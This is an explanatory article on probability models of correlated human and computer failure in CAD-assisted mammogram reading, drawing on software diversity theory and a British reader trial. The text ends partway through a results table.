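# Human-machine diversity models from computer-aided detection in breast cancer screening

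## Breast screening, computer prompts and correlated failure

Human-machine diversity models treat a person and a computer aid as two components of a single system. They estimate how often the system fails from how often each component fails and, most importantly, how often both fail on the same task. Researchers at City University London developed these models between 2003 and 2013 while studying how people read mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) with software that marks suspicious areas. They took the central idea from research into why computer programs written by teams working independently still tended to fail on the same inputs.

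### The screening task

Breast screening programmes look for cancer in women who have no symptoms. In England, the National Health Service invites women every three years from the age of 50 until they turn 71. It screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 per 1,000 women, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high as thousands more cancers found* (2026). The true number of cancers was somewhat higher, because mammograms do not show every cancer.

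The professional who examines the mammograms, usually a radiologist, is called the "reader". A reader looks at all the images of one patient, which together make up a "case", and makes a single yes-or-no decision about whether to recall her for further tests because the images raise a suspicion of cancer. Nobody diagnoses cancer at this stage.

That answer is wrong if the reader fails to recall a woman who has cancer (a false negative) or recalls a woman who does not have it (a false positive). In *Computer Aided Detection*, a chapter for a handbook on medical images, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues consider false negatives more serious, but add that needless recalls and biopsies can harm healthy women and impose substantial costs on a health service. False negatives are also frequent by the standards of reliability engineering. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory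 systems*, the paper that opened the City University work, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) warn that readers may miss well over 10% of cancers.

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that readers recall, and specificity is the share of normal cases that they do not recall. Neither means much alone, because a reader who recalled everybody would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. Youden's index combines them by adding the two and subtracting one. It is 1 for a perfect reader and 0 for a reader who recalls everyone, recalls no one or tosses a coin. The City University researchers later used it to measure how well a reader distinguishes cancers from normal cases.

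The rarity of cancer makes screening performance harder to judge. If 10 women in 1,000 have cancer, a reader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% recalls 8 of the 10 women with cancer and about 50 of the 990 without it, so roughly six out of seven recalls are false alarms. A reader who never recalled anyone would get 990 of the 1,000 decisions right, so the percentage of correct decisions is useless as a measure here. Researchers would also need the images of nearly 7,000 women to collect 60 cancers from ordinary screening at the English rate. They therefore tend to assemble sets of cases with a far higher proportion of cancers than any clinic sees, and must then consider whether readers behave differently when every third or fourth case is a cancer.

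British screening already had one safeguard against a reader's lapses before computer aids arrived. Two readers commonly examine each case (double reading), and the final decision often comes out of a group discussion, as Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) describe in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*. A computer aid therefore had to prove useful either alongside a second reader or in place of one.

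### What the software did

Computer-aided detection, or CAD, came into use in 1998. The software of that period used pattern-recognition algorithms to search a digitised copy of the X-ray film for features that can indicate cancer, and placed a mark, or "prompt", on each area it picked out. The City University studies concern the ImageChecker M1000, the market leader at the time, made by R2 Technology of Los Altos, California.

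The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ImageChecker on 26 June 1998. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record describes a system that brings regions of a mammogram to the radiologist's attention after the initial reading, to minimise "observational oversights". This approach divides the reader's job into noticing the features that matter and then judging whether they probably mean cancer. CAD was meant to help only with the noticing, and the reader still had to decide whether a marked spot was cancer.

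Readers were therefore meant to examine the films as usual and reach a decision, then check the marked copy for prompts to anything they had overlooked, and revise the decision if necessary. Strigini and colleagues point out that the marked copies had a low resolution, which discouraged readers from making a diagnosis from them. The device's labelling also warned that a missing prompt should not deter a reader from following up a finding. If readers followed this procedure exactly, prompts could add recalls but never remove one, so the aid could not lower any reader's sensitivity. But nothing in the set-up forced readers to follow it, and looking at films and prompts together is faster.

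The designers wanted the software to miss few cancers, and as a result it produced many false prompts. In their handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues cite a reported sensitivity of up to 90% for the ImageChecker and an average of 2.06 prompts per case in one study. At that rate, screening 1,000 women would produce about 2,060 prompts. If there were nine cancers among the women, the software would correctly mark about eight, or one for every 250 or so prompts, so readers had to learn to dismiss nearly all the prompts they saw.

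The City University group used a strict definition of CAD errors. CAD has a false negative when no prompt falls on the cancer, even if there are prompts elsewhere on the mammogram. If a prompt does fall on the cancer, CAD is correct, however many other prompts there are. On a normal case, any prompt is a false positive, so by this definition CAD is wrong about most healthy women.

Early evidence looked good for the manufacturer. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System* reported in 1998 that the device had raised radiologists' detection from approximately 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88. Two years later, the radiologist Linda Warren Burhenne and her co-workers estimated that prompts could have prevented 77% of readers' false negatives, which made up 21% of cancers. Such estimates count the missed cancers that the software marked, on the assumption that a reader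 with prompts would have recalled them. They also depend on the assumption that the same reader would still find every cancer found without prompts. Much of the later research concerned this second assumption, which is easy to overlook because it sounds harmless.

### Redundancy and diversity

Engineers protect a system by giving the same job to more than one component. Strigini and colleagues distinguish two benefits that a reader might get from CAD or from a second reader. The first is redundancy. People overlook things at random, through fatigue or a moment's inattention, so a second look reduces the chance of missing a feature. Even a reader who went through the same films twice would gain something.

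The other benefit is diversity, the degree to which two components fail on different cases. Many errors are systematic. Certain cancers are hard for most readers to see, and a similar second reader will probably miss them too. Algorithms also have systematic weaknesses, and the software helps more when these differ from the reader's.

In an invented example, a reader working alone recalls 80 of 100 cancers. One CAD tool correctly prompts 90 of the cancers, but the reader also misses the other 10. A second tool correctly prompts only 70, but the reader finds all 30 that it misses. If the reader recalls every correctly prompted cancer and otherwise decides as before, the first tool raises the total to 90 and the second raises it to 100. A buyer who compared the tools by sensitivity alone would therefore choose the less helpful one. No real tool would divide the cases so neatly, and a tool can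 be so unreliable that no amount of diversity makes up for it.

### Why separately written programs fail together

The mathematics of this problem predates CAD. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers tried to make critical software more reliable by having separate teams write programs for the same task. Separately written programs might protect against a design mistake that every copy of a single program would contain. Airbus, for example, used diverse software in the flight controls of the A320. Some engineers hoped that such programs would fail independently, so that two programs that each failed once in a thousand uses would fail together only once in a million.

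Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, showed why that hope was unsound. They imagined a large population of programmers, all writing a program to the same specification, and asked what proportion of the programs would fail on a particular input x. Later writers call this proportion the difficulty of x and write it θ(x). If two programs come from the population by separate random draws, then on that one input they fail independently, and the probability that both fail is θ(x) squared. A user does not know which input will come next, however, so the quantity that matters is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs, each weighted by how often it occurs. Elementary probability gives

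P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. So if some inputs are harder than others, the two programs will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams that wrote them had no contact.

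Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modeling software design diversity*, illustrate the size of the effect with a made-up case of five possible inputs. One input accounts for 99% of use, and no program ever fails on it. The other four are rare, with difficulties between 0.1 and 0.7. A randomly chosen program then fails on 0.58% of uses. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on about 0.0034% of uses, but in this case both fail on 0.37%, roughly 110 times as many. Once the first program has failed, the input must be one of the four rare ones, so the chance that the second fails too is about 64%.

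An experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986 supported this. They ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases, and versions failed together far more often than they would have if they failed independently. Yet systems of three versions deciding by majority were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single versions. Diversity helped a great deal, though less than multiplying the failure rates would suggest, and some single versions were better than some of the three-version systems.

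A reader and a piece of image-analysis software are nothing like two draws from one population, and for them a more general result is needed. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two programs come from different development methods, so that an input can be hard for one method and easy for the other. Each component now has its own difficulty function, θA(x) and θB(x). On a given input both fail with probability θA(x) × θB(x), and averaging over inputs gives

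P(both fail) = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB.

The covariance is positive when inputs that are hard for one component tend to be hard for the other, and zero when the two difficulties have no linear relation. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, when inputs that are hard for one component tend to be easy for the other. The pair then does better than it would if the components failed independently.

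For example, if two components, A and B, each fail on 40% of the cases in one half and never in the other half, each fails on 20% of all cases. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 20% of 20%, or 4%, of cases. The actual rate of joint failure depends on how much A's difficult half overlaps with B's.

| Position of the hard halves | A fails | B fails | Both fail | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
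| The same half for both | 20% | 20% | 8% | +0.04 |
| Overlapping on a quarter of all cases | 20% | 20% | 4% | 0 |
| Opposite halves | 20% | 20% | 0% | −0.04 |

Testing A and B separately would give identical results in all three rows, so it would not show whether they fail together on 8% of cases or never fail together.

It is unclear whether negative covariance occurs in real systems. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation for the versions in the Knight and Leveson experiment and a negative one for an experiment with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues concede that the second experiment was rather contrived. They think some positive correlation is likely for software, and they advise against assuming a level of dependence without measuring it.

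### The City University programme

Lorenzo Strigini, who co-wrote that 2001 review, worked at City University's Centre for Software Reliability with Andrey Povyakalo and Eugenio Alberdi. The three extended the idea of difficulty from programs to people. Peter Ayton, from the university's psychology department, joined them to study how readers make decisions, while Mark Hartswood, Rob Procter and Roger Slack of the University of Edinburgh observed readers using the software. The work began within DIRC, the Interdisciplinary Research Collaboration on Dependability, which studied computer systems together with the people who use them. It continued in the INDEED project (Interdisciplinary Design and Evaluation of Dependability). The UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council funded both, and Cancer Research UK paid for a later analysis of individual features in the mammograms.

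A British clinical trial of the ImageChecker prompted this work, and its investigators at University College London shared their data. Such trials compare readers' average sensitivity and specificity with and without the aid. Strigini and colleagues call this a "black box" measurement because it records only the results of the combined system, not the behaviour of its parts. They proposed a "clear box" method that calculates the reliability of the whole system from how the reader and the software behave on different classes of cases. In this method, "failure" means any wrong result. The software fails when it misses a cancer, whether because of a programming bug or because no algorithm could have found it. A reader's wrong decision can also count as a failure even if it was the best anyone could have made from a misleading image.

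The covariance term was one of their reasons for distrusting averages. A CAD tool that finds more cancers will not reduce readers' misses if readers already find the extra cancers.

They were also thinking about the step from trial to clinic. An average failure rate depends on the mix of cases, which engineers call the demand profile, and trial designers deliberately choose a mix unlike the clinic's. In the example above, take the first row, where the same cases are hard for both components, and let hard cases make up a tenth of the total instead of half. Each component now fails on 4% of cases, and both fail on 1.6%. Independence would give 0.16%, so joint failure is now ten times the independent figure instead of twice, although A and B have not changed. An analyst who has failure rates for each class of case can redo this calculation for a new clinic, which a single average from the trial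 does not allow. But the cases within each class must be about equally hard, and Strigini and colleagues admit that it will often be difficult to know whether they are.

An average can also hide opposite effects. If a tool does not change average sensitivity, readers may be ignoring it, or its prompts may be helping them find five more cancers in every hundred while they miss five others they would have found without it. A hospital would want to know which is happening, and so would the designer, who in the second case would need to prevent the new misses without losing the extra detections.

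The software formula does not account for that last possibility. In a two-version system, neither program receives the other's output, so each one's difficulty function stays the same whatever the other does. A human reader, however, sees where the computer has and has not placed prompts before making a final decision.

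## Two probability models of a reader with a computer aid

In their 2003 paper, Strigini and colleagues set out two models of a reader who uses CAD. One describes the procedure the designers intended, and the other allows for whatever readers actually do. Both give the probability that the reader does not recall a patient who has cancer. Every probability therefore concerns patients with cancer, and "failure" means a false negative. The reader's decision is the output of the whole system, so the system fails exactly when the reader fails.

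### Parallel detection

In the intended procedure, the reader and CAD both search for suspicious features (detection), and the reader alone judges them (classification). It is enough for one of the two searches to succeed, and the reader should give a prompted feature the same attention and skill as one that he or she noticed unaided. Engineers call two components "parallel" if the job gets done as long as either works, so this is the "parallel detection" model. It has three events:

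- Mf ("machine fails"): CAD does not prompt the features that indicate the cancer.
- Hmiss ("human misses"): the reader does not notice those features.
- Hmisclass ("human misclassifies"): the reader has the relevant features to consider but makes the wrong decision.

The system fails if both searches fail, or if at least one search succeeds and the reader then misjudges what it found:

P(false negative) = P(Mf and Hmiss) + P(not (Mf and Hmiss), and Hmisclass).

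Let D be the probability that both searches fail, and C the probability that the reader misjudges a cancer after at least one search has found it. The formula becomes

P(false negative) = D + (1 − D) × C.

D is the probability of a joint failure of two different components, so it includes the covariance term from the theory of software diversity, which Littlewood and colleagues had reviewed two years earlier:

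D = P(Mf) × P(Hmiss) + covariance of pMf(x) and pHmiss(x).

Here pMf(x) and pHmiss(x) are the probabilities that CAD and the reader miss the cancer in case x, and the covariance is over all the cancers that might occur.

Suppose, using invented figures, that CAD misses 10% of cancers, the reader overlooks 20%, and the reader misjudges 10% of those that either of them finds. Without CAD, the reader fails on 28% of cancers, made up of the 20% overlooked and a tenth of the other 80%. With CAD, if the two searches fail independently, both miss 2% of cancers and the reader with CAD fails on 11.8%. If the covariance between the two search failures is 0.04, both miss 6% and the reader with CAD fails on 15.4%. CAD then prevents 12.6 failures per hundred cancers instead of 16.2.

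Even a perfect CAD tool would leave the 10% that the reader misjudges. If CAD does not change how the reader searches or judges, it cannot do harm, because D is never greater than P(Hmiss). Anyone who adopts the parallel model therefore rules out, before looking at any data, that prompts could make a reader miss more cancers.

### Doubts about the parallel model

To use the model, an analyst needs separate figures for overlooking and misjudging, but a reader produces only one decision. If a reader does not recall a woman with cancer, the record doesn't show whether the reader missed the suspicious area or saw it and thought it harmless. Readers might not consciously perform two steps, and Strigini and colleagues did not know how to identify the information that would pass from one to the other.

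Data on readers working without CAD are plentiful, but they can safely stand in for data on readers using CAD only if CAD doesn't change the reader's own work. In their handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways it might. Readers who have already noticed an ambiguous area may treat a prompt, or the lack of one, as evidence about whether it is cancer, which brings CAD into the classification step. Readers who know that prompts are coming may also be more willing to settle provisionally on "no recall". They could then miss more cancers even if they never changed a decision because a prompt was missing.

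Independence is the remaining problem. The covariance term allows for cancers that are hard for both the reader and CAD, although it is unclear how feasible it would be to estimate. But the formula for D also requires conditional independence, meaning that on any one case the reader is equally likely to notice the cancer whether or not CAD prompts it. This is plausible if the reader searches the films before seeing any prompts, but fails if the reader looks at both together. The probability that the reader misjudges a feature might also depend on whether the reader, CAD or both had found it.

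A screening service could try to make these assumptions true, for example by using software that requires readers to mark every feature they intend to consider before it displays any prompts. Alberdi and colleagues expect such a rule to be cumbersome to enforce, especially when readers have a heavy workload and want all the help available. It would also not stop readers from relaxing in advance because they know prompts will follow.

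### The sequential model

The more general model does not separate detection from classification. CAD processes the films, then the reader looks at the films and the prompts and decides. Strigini and colleagues call this "sequential" operation because the machine's work comes before the human's. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance for companies that make CAD devices, uses the word differently, for a design in which the reader first interprets the images alone and then sees the CAD output. That is the procedure behind the parallel model. The FDA calls reading with the output available throughout "concurrent".

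The sequential model needs the following quantities for each class of cases, x:

- p(x) is the share of all cancers that belong to class x. Together these shares form the demand profile.
- P(Mf|x) is the probability that CAD fails to prompt a cancer of class x.
- P(Ms|x) is the probability that CAD succeeds, which equals 1 − P(Mf|x).
- P(Hf|Mf,x) is the probability that the reader does not recall a patient with a cancer of class x when CAD has failed to prompt it.
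- P(Hf|Ms,x) is the same probability when CAD has prompted the cancer correctly.

Within a class, the reader can fail after CAD succeeds or after CAD fails. Weighting these two possibilities by how often they occur, and then weighting the classes by how common they are, gives

P(Hf) = Σ p(x) × [P(Hf|Ms,x) × P(Ms|x) + P(Hf|Mf,x) × P(Mf|x)],

where Σ means the sum over all classes.

This formula follows from the rules of probability alone, so it holds whether readers follow the instructions, ignore the prompts or obey them blindly. But because it is so general, it can't be used to predict anything until someone supplies the numbers. An analyst risks being wrong only when assuming that numbers measured in one setting will hold in another.

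Ideally, each x would be a single case, since no two mammograms are alike. Nobody could estimate three probabilities for every possible patient, so Strigini and colleagues group similar cases into classes. For their predictions to be safe, all cases in a class should have about the same values of P(Mf|x), P(Hf|Mf,x) and P(Hf|Ms,x). In practice, an analyst would have to group cases by characteristics that are easy to identify, and hope that these capture most of the variation.

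A rearrangement makes the machine's role easier to see. Replace P(Ms|x) with 1 − P(Mf|x), collect the terms that contain P(Mf|x), and define

t(x) = P(Hf|Mf,x) − P(Hf|Ms,x).

The formula then becomes

P(Hf) = Σ p(x) × [P(Hf|Ms,x) + P(Mf|x) × t(x)].

t(x) is how much more often the reader fails when CAD has missed a cancer of class x than when CAD has prompted it. It is 1 if the reader is right exactly when CAD is right, and 0 if the reader fails equally often in both situations.

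For a single class, the formula describes a straight line, with the machine's failure probability on the horizontal axis and the reader's on the vertical axis. The line starts at P(Hf|Ms,x), where the machine never fails, and has slope t(x). When t(x) is positive, improving the machine cannot bring the reader's failure probability below P(Hf|Ms,x) unless the reader changes too.

### Easy and difficult cancers

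Strigini and colleagues work through an example with two classes of cancer. They consider the orders of magnitude of its figures realistic, though the figures do not describe any real tool. The trial has a higher share of difficult cancers than the clinic, which they call "the field".

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in the trial | 80% | 20% |
| Share of cancers in the field | 90% | 10% |
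| CAD misses the cancer | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Reader fails when CAD succeeds | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Reader fails when CAD fails | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| t(x) | 0.04 | 0.50 |

For easy cancers, the reader's failure probability is 0.14 + 0.07 × 0.04, or about 0.143. For difficult cancers it is 0.40 + 0.41 × 0.50 = 0.605. The demand profiles then give the overall figures:

Trial: 0.8 × 0.143 + 0.2 × 0.605 = 0.235.

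Field: 0.9 × 0.143 + 0.1 × 0.605 = 0.189.

The reader's performance on each class is the same in both settings, and so is CAD's. The failure probability is lower in the field only because difficult cancers are less common there.

Suppose the manufacturer can cut CAD's misses tenfold on one of the two classes. Easy cancers are nine times as common in the field, which is a reason to target them. The next table shows the results for each choice and for an imaginary machine that never misses a cancer.

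| Version of CAD | CAD sensitivity, field | Reader failure, trial | Reader failure, field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.6% | 0.235 | 0.189 |
| Ten times fewer misses on easy cancers | 95.3% | 0.233 | 0.187 |
| Ten times fewer misses on difficult cancers | 93.3% | 0.198 | 0.171 |
| No misses at all | 100% | 0.192 | 0.166 |

Counting cancers makes the reason clearer. Of 1,000 cancers in the field, 900 are easy, and the original CAD misses 63 of them. Reducing these misses tenfold adds about 57 correct prompts. But readers fail on 18% of the easy cancers that CAD misses and 14% of those it prompts, so the extra prompts prevent only about two failures. CAD also misses 41 of the 100 difficult cancers. Reducing these misses tenfold adds only 37 correct prompts, but each lowers the reader's failure probability from 0.90 to 0.40, so together they prevent about 18 failures. This version of CAD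 therefore helps readers more, even though its overall sensitivity is lower than that of the version improved on easy cancers.

The last row gives the lower bound on the number of cancers the whole system would miss, however good CAD became. Even with perfect prompts, readers would miss 166 of the 1,000 cancers, nearly nine tenths of the original 189, because they often miss cancers that CAD has correctly prompted. Better image analysis cannot reduce that number, so to lower it the service would have to train its readers, choose different ones or change how they work.

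### Why averages give the wrong answer

An analyst might hope to do without the classes and use averages over all cancers. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, so the formula becomes

P(Hf) = average of P(Hf|Ms,x) + P(Mf) × average of t(x) + covariance of P(Mf|x) and t(x).

All the averages here give each class its weight in the demand profile. In the field, the average of P(Hf|Ms,x) is 0.9 × 0.14 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.166. CAD's average failure probability is 0.104, and the average of t(x) is 0.086. Without the covariance term, the prediction would be

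0.166 + 0.104 × 0.086 = 0.175.

The correct figure is 0.189, so the covariance is about 0.014, and leaving it out would undercount missed cancers by 14 in every 1,000. The covariance is positive because CAD fails most often on the difficult cancers, where its failure makes the most difference to the reader's result. In the trial the covariance is 0.025, so an analyst could not use the trial's value for the field.

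This covariance measures whether CAD tends to fail on the cancers where the reader's result depends most on it. The covariance in the parallel model instead measures whether CAD and the reader tend to overlook the same cancers. If readers miss most cancers of some type whether or not CAD prompts them, t(x) is close to 0 for that type, and improving CAD on it would achieve little. Strigini and colleagues conclude that designers should concentrate on classes of cancer that are reasonably common and have a high t(x), instead of trying to raise CAD's average performance.

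### Two readings of t(x)

Strigini and colleagues first describe t(x) as an "importance index", a term from hardware reliability, where Z. W. Birnbaum proposed a measure in 1969 of how much a system depends on each component. Under this interpretation, a t(x) of 0.50 means that if CAD correctly prompted the cancers in that class that it now misses, the reader would detect an additional half of them. The designer's calculation above relies on this interpretation, which can be wrong.

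The problem is that a class may contain cases of differing difficulty. In an invented class of 200 cancers, half are clear and half are faint. Readers ignore the prompts, so they miss 10% of the clear cancers and 60% of the faint ones whether or not CAD marks them. CAD also misses more of the faint cancers than the clear ones.

| | Missed by CAD | Reader fails on these | Prompted by CAD | Reader fails on these |
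|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 clear cancers | 20 | 2 (10%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| 100 faint cancers | 80 | 48 (60%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| All 200 | 100 | 50 (50%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |

The value of t is 0 for both the clear and the faint cancers. But an analyst who has not separated them sees readers fail on half of the cancers that CAD misses and a fifth of those it prompts, and calculates a t of 0.30. That analyst would predict that perfect prompts would lower readers' failure rate from 35% to 20%, when it would in fact stay at 35%.

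For this reason, Strigini and colleagues suggest the more cautious name "coherence index". A high value means that the reader and CAD tend to be right and wrong together, either because CAD influences the reader or because the same cancers are hard for both to detect. Separating these two causes would take a more detailed analysis, perhaps with larger trials, which they accept may be infeasible.

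Merging the classes produces the same kind of error even in the two-class example, where each class is assumed to be uniform. Over all cancers in the field, the reader fails on 46% of those that CAD misses and 16% of those it prompts. The apparent t is 0.31, more than three times the true average of 0.086. The merged figures also put the lower bound at 0.157 instead of 0.166, so they overstate how useful a perfect machine would be.

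t(x) compares two situations in which the reader has CAD, so it does not measure how the reader would do without CAD. Readers who distrust CAD and disregard it have a t(x) of 0 on every case, but they may still do worse than unaided readers if the prompts distract them.

In the example, readers fail on 90% of the difficult cancers that CAD misses. If the parallel model is right, a missing prompt doesn't affect them, so they would also fail on 90% of difficult cancers without CAD. By the same logic, they would fail on 18% of easy cancers and 25.2% of all cancers in the field. CAD would then have reduced their failure rate from 25.2% to 18.9%. But perhaps readers take a missing prompt as reassurance, and without CAD would fail on only 50% of difficult cancers and 15% of easy ones. Their overall failure rate without CAD would then be 18.5%, so CAD would have made them slightly worse. Both situations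 fit the same table of parameters, so only a comparison with unaided readers on the same cases could show which is true.

### From the trial to the clinic

The sequential formula is useful for prediction because each kind of change affects a particular term. A new mix of cancers changes p(x). Better algorithms, poor maintenance or differences in the films change P(Mf|x). Readers with different skills have different values of P(Hf|Ms,x) and P(Hf|Mf,x), and those values may drift as readers get used to the tool. An analyst can change one term and recalculate with the others fixed, as in the example.

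But changing one term may also change another. Strigini and colleagues call these changes "indirect effects". One possible cause is the prevalence of cancer, the share of all patients who have it. Prevalence is not in the formula, because p(x) describes only how the cancers divide into classes. If readers miss more cancers when cancer is rare, P(Hf|Ms,x) and P(Hf|Mf,x) will both be higher in the clinic than in the trial, and reweighting the classes will not correct for that.

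*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) gives evidence that the effect can be large. The researchers added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Fourteen radiologists took part, and each case went to one of them. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of the cases they read. Months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory.

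The two settings differed in more than prevalence, since the radiologists in the laboratory knew that they were in an experiment and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that motivation explains the result, because they would expect readers to try harder for patients who seemed real. For users of the sequential model, the exact cause matters less than the size of the gap. The cancers were identical, so the demand profile was too. An analyst who adjusted the laboratory result only for the mix of cancers would have predicted a 12% miss rate in the clinic. The FDA guidance also warns that adding extra cancers to a study will probably change readers' performance.

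Readers may also adapt to the machine. In the example, cutting CAD's misses on difficult cancers lowers the failure probability from 0.189 to 0.171. If readers respond to the better tool by paying slightly less attention, and miss 16% instead of 14% of the easy cancers that it prompts, the failure probability rises to 0.187, erasing nearly all the gain. A change this small in readers' behaviour would be hard to detect in a trial, which is one reason to trust the model mainly for small changes to the machine.

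Strigini and colleagues counter that readers may not see enough of CAD's misses to notice an improvement, because CAD misses few cancers and cancer itself is rare. At the English rate of nine cancers per 1,000 women screened, a tool that misses a tenth of them misses about one cancer for every 1,100 women. A reader with 5,000 cases a year would encounter four or five such misses, and would not necessarily find out about them. If the manufacturer halved that number, the reader would have little to react to.

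This is reasonable for missed cancers, but readers also judge a tool in other ways. A tool that misses fewer cancers may produce more false prompts, which readers see all day. Experience may also mislead readers. Alberdi and colleagues point out that readers learn over time that CAD can fail, but also that it is usually right when it marks nothing, so they may come to rely on the absence of prompts. That would raise P(Hf|Mf,x) even if the software stayed the same.

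What people are told about CAD can also affect how much they rely on it. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, told people about the benefits or costs of CAD before they searched mammograms with it. This made no difference in the first experiment. In the second, a stronger warning and stronger instructions about the costs reduced over-reliance, the extra errors people make when CAD is wrong. A third experiment, in which cancers were less common, gave a similar result. So two clinics with identical software could have different values of t(x) if they train their readers differently.

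Strigini and colleagues foresaw the objection that all this makes the model useless, and that only large trials under realistic conditions can settle how well a human-machine system works. They reply that such trials may be infeasible, and that the model at least lets an analyst use what psychologists know about how people adapt to choose a range of plausible values and calculate the resulting range of failure probabilities. This is a fair defence of the model as a way of organising uncertainty, but it does not justify treating 0.171 as a forecast.

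### The data the model needs

For simplicity, the two-class example assumes that a trial has measured every probability precisely. This would be difficult in a real trial, because P(Hf|Mf,x) can be estimated only from cancers that CAD has missed. If 60 cancers were divided as in the example's trial, 48 would be easy and 12 difficult, and CAD would miss about three of the easy ones and five of the difficult ones. Adding readers would give more decisions about those eight cancers, but would not show whether the cancers were typical. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, had this problem with the British trial, which had about 16 CAD misses, too few for the analysis they wanted.

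One solution is to collect cancers that CAD is known to miss. The FDA guidance advises companies against choosing extra cases according to how their own device performed on them. In a study of the device's overall performance, choosing cases this way would largely determine the result. Such a sample is more useful for the sequential model, because P(Mf|x) can be estimated from a different sample. The selected cancers must, however, resemble the other cancers in that class that CAD misses. If they are unusually faint, the estimate of P(Hf|Mf,x) will be too high, and CAD's failures will look more harmful than they are.

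### What false negatives leave out

Strigini and colleagues say that the same equations describe false positives, but to save space they present only the version for false negatives. A model of false negatives alone cannot show whether a change to CAD is worthwhile, because a reader who recalled every woman would score perfectly on it.

In the version for false positives, the classes would consist of normal cases, Mf would mean that CAD had placed a prompt on a healthy woman's mammogram, and Hf would mean that the reader had recalled her. Healthy women are so numerous that small changes in these probabilities would affect many of them. The better of the two improvements in the example finds about 18 more of every 1,000 cancers, which is one more cancer for every 6,000 women screened if nine in 1,000 have cancer. If the same software change also produced more false prompts, and these raised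 recalls among healthy women by one percentage point, about 60 more healthy women out of those 6,000 would be recalled.

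## The British trial of 50 readers and its reanalysis

The City University group took its data from a trial that Paul Taylor of University College London and his co-workers ran for the NHS's Health Technology Assessment programme. They first published results in 2004, and *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity* (Taylor, Champness and colleagues, 2005) gave the full account. The trial was meant to establish whether CAD had a place in British breast screening. Alberdi and colleagues explain that if CAD raised the sensitivity of less qualified readers, especially radiographers (who normally take the X-rays), a radiographer with CAD might replace a radiologist as the second reader.

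### How the trial worked

Fifty readers from five English screening centres took part between January 2001 and July 2002: 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers trained to read films, and five breast clinicians. All of them read at least 5,000 mammograms a year (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008, *CAD in mammography*). Each reader examined the same 180 cases twice, once with the ImageChecker's prompts and once without them. The investigators divided the cases into three sets of 60, randomised the order of the two conditions for each reader, and left at least a week between the two readings of a set.

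Of the 180 women, 120 were healthy and 60 had cancer. Routine screening had detected 40 of the cancers. The other 20, a third of the total, were "interval cancers", which were found after readers in the screening service had failed to recall the women. A panel of radiologists had reviewed these women's screening films and classified them as false negatives.

In both conditions, readers had the films on a standard viewer and a paper printout of the digitised images. With CAD, the printout also showed the prompts. Readers marked suspicious features on the paper, graded them, and chose one of four answers: recall, discuss but probably recall, discuss but probably not recall, or no recall. In a training session, the investigators told readers how often to expect prompts and showed them examples of cases where CAD tends to place inappropriate prompts. They also asked readers to look at the films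 in the normal way before turning to the CAD output but, as in ordinary use, did not enforce that order. Readers decided alone, without the earlier mammograms and medical records they would have had in a clinic.

### No average effect

Taylor and colleagues found no significant difference between reading with and without CAD. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was 76% to 80% in both conditions. For specificity, it was 81% to 86% without CAD and 81% to 87% with it. CAD did little to bring radiographers up to the radiologists' standard, partly because they were not clearly worse without it. The interval for sensitivity without CAD was 71% to 81% for radiographers and 75% to 81% for radiologists.

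The investigators then gave CAD an easier test by favoring cancers that it prompted when they selected cases. Thirty-five readers examined 120 new cases, including 44 cancers that a reader had previously missed. Sensitivity rose from 78% to 81% and specificity from 86% to 87%, but neither change was quite statistically significant. The interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 0.3 percentage points to a gain of 6.4. An economic analysis of both studies found that CAD would increase costs.

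Taylor and colleagues concluded that they had not made the case for CAD in the national programme. They suggested three reasons: CAD produced too many false prompts, was relatively poor at finding subtle cancers, and could not help readers decide whether a prompted feature was cancer. They also thought that readers might use the prompts better with more practice, and that the effects of routine use might be too small or too slow for an experiment to detect.

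A simpler explanation is that readers ignored the prompts. The City University group doubted this, because a mixture of help and harm can also produce an average effect of zero. Since every reader had judged every case in both conditions, the group could use the trial data to test which explanation was true.

### Potential and achieved benefit

In their 2005 reanalysis, Alberdi and colleagues sorted the readers' decisions by whether CAD had prompted the cancer correctly. CAD had correctly prompted 45 of the 60 cancers and missed the other 15. The 50 readers' decisions should have totaled 3,000 in each condition, but a few records were missing, which left 2,994.

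| | 45 cancers that CAD prompted | 15 cancers that CAD missed | All 60 cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader misses without CAD | 314 (14.0%) | 427 (57.1%) | 741 (24.7%) |
| Reader misses with CAD | 279 (12.4%) | 445 (59.4%) | 724 (24.2%) |

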